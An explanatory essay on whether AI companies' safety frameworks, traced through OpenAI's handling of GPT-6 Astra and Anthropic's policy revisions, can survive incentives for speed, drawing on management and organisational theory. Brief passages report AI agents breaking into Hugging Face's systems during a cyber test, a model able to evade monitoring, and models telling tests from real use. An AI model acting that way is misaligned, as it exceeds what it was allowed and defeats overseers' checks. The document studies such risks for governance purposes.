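# Whether sincere AI safety frameworks fail under the incentives of the companies that run them

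## What a safety framework promises and what counts as failure

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds. These dangers could kill large numbers of people or do economic damage on a national scale. The usual examples are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond the point where people can supervise it. The main promise in most frameworks is that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability (a threshold), the company will add stronger safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft. Many companies also make a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until the required safeguards are in place.

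Companies write these policies themselves and mostly check their own compliance. They also compete for customers, investors and researchers, and they reward staff for helping them compete. Lawmakers have started to build the frameworks into reporting rules, which makes it a practical question whether even a sincere policy can work under these incentives.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind later published its Frontier Safety Framework.

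A government summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned safety frameworks from a habit of a few companies into an industry practice. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, counts at least twelve companies with a framework, more than double the number at the start of 2025. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the spring of 2025, lists six signatories that had missed the deadline and published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

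By METR's count, all twelve documents describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it.

### One rule from start to finish

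OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good one to follow through, because in 2026 a model crossed its highest threshold.

A company first chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger outside the list triggers none of the later steps. OpenAI took political persuasion off the list in 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

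Each danger then has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

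Next, staff run automated tests, compile the results in a report, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that can ask for deeper study. In the summer of 2026, they tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of those flaws, so it built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

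Under the framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not just scores. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold.

By then OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and had extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models, and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. Not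 all of these measures were due to the framework. The two-week pause was a response to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, while working on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

The last step is the decision to release. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

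| Step | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Name the danger | OpenAI; the Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind it | Outside experts, where OpenAI consults them |
| Set the threshold | OpenAI | Outside experts, where OpenAI consults them |
| Test the model | OpenAI staff | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks it warranted; for Astra's cyber abilities, the security company Irregular |
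| Judge the result | The Safety Advisory Group | A committee of OpenAI's board, which can ask for reports |
| Require safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks it warranted |
| Approve or delay release | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, which can reverse the decision |

The company thus makes the decision at every step and does most of the checking. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it is part of the company. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote, and they sometimes have little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but could not finish testing the model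 as an agent. In November 2026, after Astra's release, OpenAI began to let METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards from the inside, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is a real change in who does the checking. Other companies also have weak outside checking. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) wrote that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority over decisions.

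### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is a policy-practice gap, where a company does not follow its own framework. OpenAI would have such a gap if it released a Critical model without the safeguards assessment that the cyber rule requires. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a persistent gap of this kind across the industry. But their examples include missing thresholds and vague triggers, which are faults in the documents as much as in the companies' conduct.

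A vague document also makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until a Critical standard existed. When OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the standard. A stricter reader could reply that on 18 August OpenAI still referred to the revision of its framework in the future tense. The wording allows either reading, and a rule about catastrophic risk should be clearer.

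A company can also follow its policy exactly and barely reduce the danger. This means-ends gap can arise from weaknesses in the tests or the safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and it has further layers of protection in addition to refusals. Whether that is enough depends on what "sufficiently minimize" means, and OpenAI gives no figure. For that reason, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't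 much of a commitment".

The problem extends to the rest of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that did only what its framework describes would fall well short of what those industries expect. A low score does not prove that a company is careless, however, since it may do more than it has written down.

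An escape clause can widen the gap between what a framework requires and what it is meant to achieve, without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But when each company measures the risk it adds against what others have already released, the baseline can rise a little with every release. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI and Anthropic belong, calls this "risk creep". It also gives the counterargument that a company holding to a fixed standard may fall behind rivals who take less care.

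Finally, a company can rewrite a promise before having to keep it. The Seoul pledges allowed companies to change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, including version 3.0 of February 2026, which the Future of Life Institute criticized. Revision is not a failure in itself, because the science of testing is young and a rule from 2023 may be wrong. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite removed persuasion, but it also added safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes inside the company, which the same critical commentary described as a clear improvement. A revision is a failure when it drops a requirement that was about to become a burden to the company and puts nothing equally protective in its place. Judging this requires knowing when the change came and what the old rule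 would have required at that time.

### What it means for a company to be sincere

All of these failures can happen in a company full of well-meaning people, and two features of working life help explain how. One is the incentive system, which is everything that rewards or punishes people for what they do at work, including pay, shares, promotion, deadlines, status and the threat of dismissal. Nobody has to design it as a whole. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide on releases also decide each year whether to reappoint the people who advise them on safety. An adviser who keeps recommending delay may suffer nothing for it, but has reason to wonder whether they will be reappointed.

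Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation treat danger, bad news and dissent. Two companies could offer the same pay and set the same deadlines, yet an engineer with a worrying test result just before a launch might expect thanks at one and irritation at the other. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation, but whether people do so depends largely on what they have seen happen to colleagues who did.

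Sincerity is harder to define, because people in the same company may want different things from a framework. The researchers who draft it may want strict limits. Executives may want them too, as long as the next model ships on time, while investors may see the document as an inexpensive way to guard against regulation and engineers may see it as more paperwork. Leaders usually make the final decision, so the drafters' good faith is not enough. A framework is sincere if both its drafters and the company's leaders intend it to govern decisions, including those that require sacrifices. It is performative if the company keeps it mainly for the impression it makes and does not intend to make those sacrifices. Drafters may therefore write a performative framework without knowing that their leaders never meant to follow it when doing so required sacrifices.

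Leaders who meant a promise in 2023 may think differently after a rival's launch or a new round of investment, and some of them will have left. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a company is sincere both when it adopts a policy and when the policy first interferes with its plans. A company may also be sincere about a conditional promise, such as one that openly allows it to loosen its safeguards if rivals do.

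What a company gives up to follow its safety framework is the best available evidence of its sincerity, though imperfect. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is consistent with leaders who mean to keep their framework, but also with a company that had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and would have tightened its controls whatever its policy.

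Different readings of such evidence lead to three views of the frameworks. The first is that rewards for speed, revenue and staying ahead make frameworks fail even when their authors and the companies' leaders fully intend to keep them. The second is that companies maintain these policies mainly to win the trust of the public and governments, and do not intend to make serious sacrifices for them. The third is that public goals make AI development safer even when they are not binding, because they push a company to finish safety work it would otherwise put off.

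## The view that rewards for speed defeat sincere policies

People who hold this view don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Their argument is much older than AI companies and comes mostly from management research, economics and the study of industrial accidents.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the idea its best-known form in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 article that he updated in 1995. Kerr (1995) argued that people work out which activities are rewarded and do those, often neglecting almost everything else. A manager who hopes for one kind of behaviour but rewards another will usually get the behaviour they reward.

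Kerr describes a large American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately but judged accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained about underpayments, but many kept quiet about overpayments. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, and asking a doctor to clarify a claim took time. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" They had little reason to resist it, since an outstanding worker got a raise of 5%, almost everyone else got 4%, and a grossly negligent worker still got 3%. Workers lost the whole raise if they were absent or late three times within six months, so the company rewarded attendance more than good work.

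Nobody in this story wanted to overpay, but the company had chosen a measure that caught one kind of error and missed the other. An AI company can easily do the same, because everyone notices a missed launch date, while a dangerous ability that testers overlooked may stay hidden for months.

Kerr's list of common follies includes two that apply to safety frameworks. Managers hope for quality but reward staff for shipping on schedule, even with defects. They also hope to hear bad news early but reward people who bring good news and agree with the boss.

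Kerr thinks intelligent managers keep doing this partly because they like simple numbers, which work well for predictable tasks and badly for others, and partly because they reward what they can see. A basketball player's points are easier to count than the passes that helped teammates score. Managers may also care more about fairness than about results. During the Vietnam war, American soldiers went home after a fixed tour of duty, which spread the danger more evenly but gave each soldier less personal reason to help win. Kerr's last explanation is that the people in charge are sometimes hypocrites who want the behavior they reward. That would support the view that frameworks exist mainly to win trust, so it does not help the argument here.

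Kerr's cases illustrate the effect but don't measure its strength. In Broward County, Florida, courts paid psychiatrists $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 such proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. We can't tell how much the fees contributed to this suspiciously high rate without knowing the results under equal fees. Kerr also grants that some employees will do a job well without any reward for it, which leaves open how large a reward for something else must be before they stop doing so.

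### How a conscientious employee cuts back on safety

Economists' standard approach to this question is the multitask model, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks more easily than others. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not cover.

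In the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, at some personal cost. The employer sees only measures of performance that contain random errors, and pays a fixed wage plus a set amount for each unit of measured performance. The employee weighs the expected pay against the cost of the effort and the discomfort of an uncertain income, and adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. If two tasks compete for the same hours, more work on one raises the cost of working on the other. A bonus therefore affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

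Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the common assumption that people work only for financial reward. In their model, employees enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it for a fixed wage. This matters here because the question is whether safety frameworks fail even when the people running them care about safety.

A small version of the model has just two tasks. It uses a cost function that also appears in later work by Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*. A sincere employee divides effort between speed (e₁) and safety (e₂). The company pays b for each unit of speed. It cannot measure safety and pays nothing for it, but the employee values each unit of safety at m. Leaving out the fixed wage, which does not affect the choice, the employee tries to make this sum as large as possible:

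U = b·e₁ + m·e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − k·e₁·e₂

The last two terms are the cost of effort. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete for the same time and energy. At 0 they are independent, and close to 1 they compete for nearly all of it.

At the best choice, a small change in either kind of effort makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative of U with respect to each effort to zero gives two conditions:

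b = e₁ + k·e₂

m = e₂ + k·e₁

The first condition can be rewritten as e₁ = b − k·e₂. Putting this into the second gives m = e₂ + k·b − k²·e₂, and therefore:

e₂ = (m − k·b) / (1 − k²)

Similarly, e₁ = (b − k·m) / (1 − k²). Both formulas hold as long as both efforts are positive. Once b reaches m/k, the employee stops doing safety work.

The table uses m = 1 and k = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

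| Pay per unit of speed (b) | Speed effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Because m is the same in every row, the employee in the bottom row cares about safety as much as the one in the top row, and could honestly say so in a staff survey. The bottom-row employee also works harder overall, so a manager might see only a productive colleague with the right values. The reward b includes any promotion or status that fast work brings, as well as cash.

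The result depends on the two tasks competing. If work on one makes the other easier, k is negative and a reward for speed increases safety effort. With k = −0.5, for example, safety effort rises from 2 to 2.67 as b goes from 1 to 2. Some AI safety work may be like this, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Other work, such as two more weeks of looking for weapons knowledge in a finished model, mostly delays the launch. The argument is therefore strongest for parts of a framework that take time and add nothing to the product, such as pre-release tests and pause commitments.

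### Why sincere leaders may not lower the rewards

There is an obvious objection. If the leaders want safety, and rewards for speed crowd it out, they should reward speed less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion. In the two-task example, if the company can measure speed perfectly and cannot measure safety at all, the best rate of pay for speed is:

b = B₁ − k·B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a unit of speed and a unit of safety are worth to the company. If B₁ is 2 and the company cares only about speed, it would pay its employee 2 per unit of speed, and the employee would do no safety work. If B₁ and B₂ are both 2, the company would pay 1 per unit of speed and get equal amounts of speed and safety.

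Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that paying no bonus is best when a job combines a measured task with an essential unmeasured one, and any hour spent on one is lost to the other. They suggest that homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time because the builder would rush the details that the homeowner cannot check. Fast-food chains also seem to fit the theory. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This is decent evidence about how firms set pay, but it does not test the theory on safety.

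A sincere company could therefore solve much of the problem through pay if it did not have to compete for staff. Bénabou and Tirole study employers who cannot directly observe how talented an applicant is. A higher fixed salary attracts weaker applicants as well as strong ones, while a large bonus attracts mainly those who expect to earn it. Companies that compete hard for talent therefore raise bonuses above the level that best balances measured and unmeasured work, and the unmeasured work suffers. In the model, total welfare is highest when competition for staff is moderate.

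Bénabou and Tirole quote Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, describing how this felt on Wall Street before the financial crisis: "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". A leader in this position may fully understand the problem. In the model, an industry-wide cap on bonuses can restore the balance, unless companies find other ways to reward the same people.

This is probably the best answer to the objection, because AI companies also compete for researchers whose talent is hard to judge from outside. But the evidence for it comes mostly from banking and executive pay, and much of it is indirect. In a 2013 survey of financial staff in the United States and Britain, 26% believed that their company's pay plans encouraged people to compromise ethical standards or break the law. That share is worrying, but the survey recorded opinions and did not show that competition for talent caused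 the problem.

### How reasonable steps add up to danger

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how ordinary cost and workload pressures can make a policy fail even without bonuses.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: the point where the company goes out of business, the most work people will accept, and the limit of safe operation. Staff constantly move within this space because no procedure covers every situation and they often have several tasks at once. They try shortcuts and keep the ones that work.

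Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random motion of gas molecules, but overall they drift in one direction. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and employees find easier methods to avoid overload. Both bring the work closer to the limit of safe operation, and it will probably cross that limit eventually unless someone continuously pushes back.

This can happen without anyone being reckless. Rasmussen points out that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. Many departures from the rules are sensible responses to real conditions. A gap between policy and practice therefore does not prove bad faith, or even danger. It matters more whether the gap keeps growing and whether anyone is watching it.

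Backup protections can make the drift harder to notice. Dangerous industries use several layers of defence so that one failure does not cause a disaster, so when someone weakens one layer, usually nothing happens. The shortcut looks safe, and it may be safe as long as the other layers are intact. But the person taking it often cannot know whether colleagues in another department have taken shortcuts too. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay over time under steady cost pressure. This is close to what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept warning signs as routine.

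AI safety frameworks also rely on layers of protection, including tests, filters, monitoring and security against theft. At a hypothetical company, testers normally get four weeks with a new model. Before one launch they take three, because the previous model was similar and showed nothing alarming. The tests find no serious problem, so the security team postpones a new control until after the launch. The monitoring team assumes the control is in place and reviews fewer of the model's actions. Each team has a good reason for its decision, but each relies on a protection that another team has just weakened. No one in this example receives a bonus for speed, so abolishing such bonuses would not prevent these decisions.

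Rasmussen's account explains well how conscientious people can cause a disaster together, but it doesn't show how often they do. He developed it partly from studies of disasters, such as the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, and it is easy to trace a path to a disaster once it has happened. Such studies are much less likely to include companies that drifted for years without an accident, or that noticed the drift and corrected it.

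He was also sceptical of some common remedies. Safety campaigns help only while they last, and wider safety margins tend to shrink as people adapt to them. He thought it more promising to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near them. The thresholds in a safety framework are an attempt to do this, but their usefulness depends on how well the tests behind them locate those limits.

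### Hiring people who care

A company can try to solve the problem by hiring people who are strongly committed to safety, which means raising m in the two-task example. If m rises from 1 to 1.5, the safety effort of an employee who gets 2 per unit of speed goes from 0 back to 0.67.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend a version of this approach against Kerr. They argue that organisations often have to pursue conflicting goals. A police force may present itself as fighting crime, for instance, while its officers also do a lot of what amounts to social work. No reward system can remove every such conflict, so organisations need people who can handle inconsistent demands and bring some "goodness" to the job. An AI company that wants to be both fast and careful is in a similar position, and it is not foolish to reward speed while hoping that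 staff will also use their judgement.

Bénabou and Tirole's model gives this reply some support. In the model, competition between employers does no harm, and can help, when workers are equally talented but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured task. A company with a reputation for taking safety seriously may therefore attract committed people without starting a bonus race.

Hiring works best when rewards for speed are fairly stable. To keep safety effort constant in the example, m must rise by half a unit for every unit increase in b. A successful funding round can multiply the value of employees' shares within months, and their commitment to safety is unlikely to grow as fast. A company that expands quickly may also start to hire mainly for technical skill, which lowers the average commitment even if the original staff remain as committed as before.

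A sense of mission can also make people want to go faster. Some employees may sincerely want safety and believe that the world will be safer if their company stays ahead of less careful rivals. This belief gives them an extra reason to value speed, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher b. Selecting for commitment will not solve the problem unless the company also knows what its applicants are committed to. Commitment also does little against the kind of drift that Rasmussen described, where people take risks they cannot see.

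### Measuring and rewarding safety

If the company could measure safety work, it could pay for it. A payment of s per unit would replace m with m + s in the formula. When b is 2, a payment of 0.5 has the same effect as hiring the more committed employee.

This can work where the evidence is easy to check and hard to fake. A company can count what share of its models' activity it monitors, or how long it takes to fix a security flaw. It is much harder to measure whether testers made a serious effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A report that finds no danger may follow months of excellent work or a few careless days. A year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a company was careful either, because catastrophes are rare even when people are careless.

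Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), considers an employee who can shift effort freely between quantity and quality. If quality is essential, the employer has to reward both equally. If the measure of quality is unreliable, both rewards have to be weak, because otherwise employees bear too much risk from bad luck. With no measure of quality, it is best to offer no bonus for either. Better measurement of safety therefore does not allow a company to keep its large rewards for speed and add a small one for safety.

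People can also game a measure. In Holmström's example, Wells Fargo set its branch managers ambitious targets for selling extra products and checked their results daily. As the targets became tighter, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling the customers. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. An AI company that paid its staff for each completed safety test should expect many completed tests, but not necessarily difficult ones.

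Kerr encouraged companies to align rewards with the behaviour they want. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) makes the broader criticism that later research on management control increasingly treated measurement and bonuses as enough to produce that behaviour, and neglected the other ways companies influence their staff. Psychologists have also found evidence that rewards can sometimes weaken people's own motivation for a task. If a safety bonus makes careful work feel like just another target, m may fall as s rises.

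When evidence about an employee's work takes years to arrive, delaying part of their pay until then looks like a good compromise. Requiring employees to hold shares for a long time has a similar effect, because a serious accident would reduce the shares' value. But shares reflect only the company's own losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Bénabou and Tirole also find that companies delay less pay than they would like because they fear losing talented staff to rivals that pay sooner.

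### Giving someone a veto

A company can also take the decision away from the people it rewards for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can often do better by dividing tasks between two jobs, one with strong incentives for work that is easy to measure and one with weak incentives for work that is hard to measure. Employers can also forbid choices that they would otherwise have to discourage through pay.

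In the two-task example, a safety reviewer with no reward for speed puts in one unit of safety effort, the maximum when m = 1. The company could instead refuse to release any model until the product team has put in at least 0.67 units of safety effort. Even with b = 2, safety effort would then stay at 0.67, and speed effort would fall from 2 to 1.67. The company would need a reviewer who could tell when the work was inadequate, but not more virtuous employees or a precise measure of everyone's effort.

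This seems the strongest of the three replies, but the product team would still benefit from a lower requirement, so the pressure moves to whoever sets the requirement or decides whether the team has met it. That person's pay and job security must not depend on launches, and their evidence must come from people who are not working to the launch deadline. The decision must also bind the company's leaders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not meet this last condition, because it can only advise. The board has something closer to a veto, but it is further from the technical evidence.

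Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their analysis exaggerates how easily an employer can separate tasks. An engineer makes hundreds of choices that affect safety while building a model, and a reviewer at the end sees only some of the results of those choices. If the engineers had no time to look for a dangerous ability, the reviewer may have no grounds for a veto. A final check is more useful when the company also gives reviewers access during development and the authority to demand more tests.

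A reviewer who has a veto but gets no credit for speed may block harmless releases, especially while the tests are crude and wrongly blocking a release hurts the reviewer's reputation less than wrongly approving one. After several false alarms, even leaders who sincerely want a strong framework could reasonably argue for removing the veto.

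## The view that the policies exist mainly to win trust

The remedies above assume that a company's leaders want their safety framework to work. Critics who think the frameworks exist mainly to win trust doubt this. Sociologists have studied how organisations use policies to win trust for decades, and their account is less accusatory than it sounds.

### Rules that make an organisation look responsible

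Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as rules and departments, because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. In return, the organisations gain legitimacy, meaning that investors, courts and governments accept them as competent and well run. Most theorists in the 1970s thought that organisations adopted these structures to coordinate complicated work, but researchers who watched people at work kept finding that many rules were broken and many decisions were never carried out.

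An AI company could use a safety framework to reassure a government before a release and to defend itself after an accident. Companies already commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a sensible procedure. Similarly, a business needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because without them it could be charged with negligence or the state could close the building.

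Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school failed to educate a graduate. An AI company's customers find out within days whether a model writes good code, but they have no simple way to check whether the company has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Appearances should therefore matter more in safety than in the rest of the business.

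Following such rules strictly would often hinder the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations solve this problem by decoupling, which means keeping the rules separate from daily work. These organisations state their goals vaguely, leave decisions to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Managers keep inspections to a minimum, partly because inspecting staff implies distrust. Boards and government agencies tend to cooperate by accepting stated goals at face value.

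This view doesn't require anyone to be lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith involved is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A framework could begin as a bid for legitimacy even though its drafters and the chief executive believe in it. Such leaders are hard to classify as sincere or performative, because they may never have asked themselves what they would sacrifice for the framework.

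The article presents a theory with illustrations, many from schools and hospitals. Meyer and Rowan did not measure how common decoupling is, and they took no position on whether it makes organisations less effective overall.

### Following the rules without reaching the goal

Outside pressure on organisations has grown since 1977. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the later research and argued that demands for transparency and accountability push organisations to do what their policies require. But often nobody knows whether the required activity achieves its purpose, a problem they call the means-ends gap. They concluded that this gap had become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. As organisations try to monitor work whose effects they cannot see, they become more complex, reform themselves constantly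 and often divert resources from their main goals.

Suppose a government requires an AI company to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons. The company runs the tests, and an auditor confirms that they took place. If the tests cannot reveal what a determined expert could get out of the model, the company has complied fully but the public is hardly safer, and an auditor who checks only the procedure will not notice. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

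Extensive testing and long reports therefore do not refute the critics, because real activity may be the most convincing way to look responsible. But Bromley and Powell's argument also weakens the critics' claim, which they make often, that constant revision is a sign of bad faith. It implies that an honest organisation would also keep revising if it could not tell whether its methods work.

### How judges came to accept the appearance

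The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about how to comply. Employers set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found that people inside these organisations came to see such structures as signs of compliance, and that judges later did too. They call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law means.

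*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined how this affected court cases, using a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the existence of such procedures without examining them. This does not prove that the uncritical reasoning caused the victories, because judges may look less closely at an employer's procedures when the employee's case is weak for other reasons. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (Albiston, 2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, also leaves open the question of when symbolic procedures might be effective after all.

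The same thing could happen with AI. Lawmakers are still deciding what a careful AI company must do, and the companies have already written their own standards. After a disaster, a judge might accept a published framework as evidence of reasonable care. California's SB 53 offers some protection, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that says it "may" pause does not violate its framework by continuing.

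### Promises that the maker can rewrite

Critics also ask who can change the frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Karnofsky, who had led the new version's development at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

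Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that when he asked Anthropic employees about what he saw as an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. They said the policy, unlike any such vague promise, was an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. The text had always allowed revisions, but by Habryka's account, people who warned that Anthropic would use this freedom were often dismissed or insulted.

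His reasoning applies to any company. Suppose its leaders promise to pause when a model reaches a threshold, but can change the promise whenever they like. When a model reaches the threshold, they will pause if they think it wise, and otherwise they will change the promise. They would have acted the same way without the promise. Whether the company pauses therefore depends on what its leaders think at the time, and outsiders can learn little about that from the threshold.

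Karnofsky replied that "we can revise anytime" was inaccurate, since he had begun pushing for the change a year earlier and it had taken a great deal of work. He wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, though less so than this one, and thinks people should judge each on its merits. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, which concedes much of the critics' case.

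Habryka's argument holds fully only if a company can change a promise without any burden. A year of work is a burden, and so is lost trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see all such promises from AI companies as worthless. A company facing these deterrents will probably keep a promise that is mildly inconvenient and rewrite one that threatens its business. But a pause commitment is most likely to matter when it threatens the business. The commitment would be firmer if the company needed an outsider's consent to weaken it, as it would with a contract. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to change its policy.

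The argument gives outsiders good reason not to rely on a revisable promise, but it does not show that the people who made it were pretending. Some of Habryka's evidence suggests they were not. He had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. They insisted that it was on track to do so and would pause if it failed. This sounds more like overconfidence than cynicism, although the employees' beliefs do not show what the leaders intended.

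### Plans that imply too much confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) also complain mainly of overconfidence. They wrote their review of five companies' frameworks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, though the views in it are the three reviewers' own.

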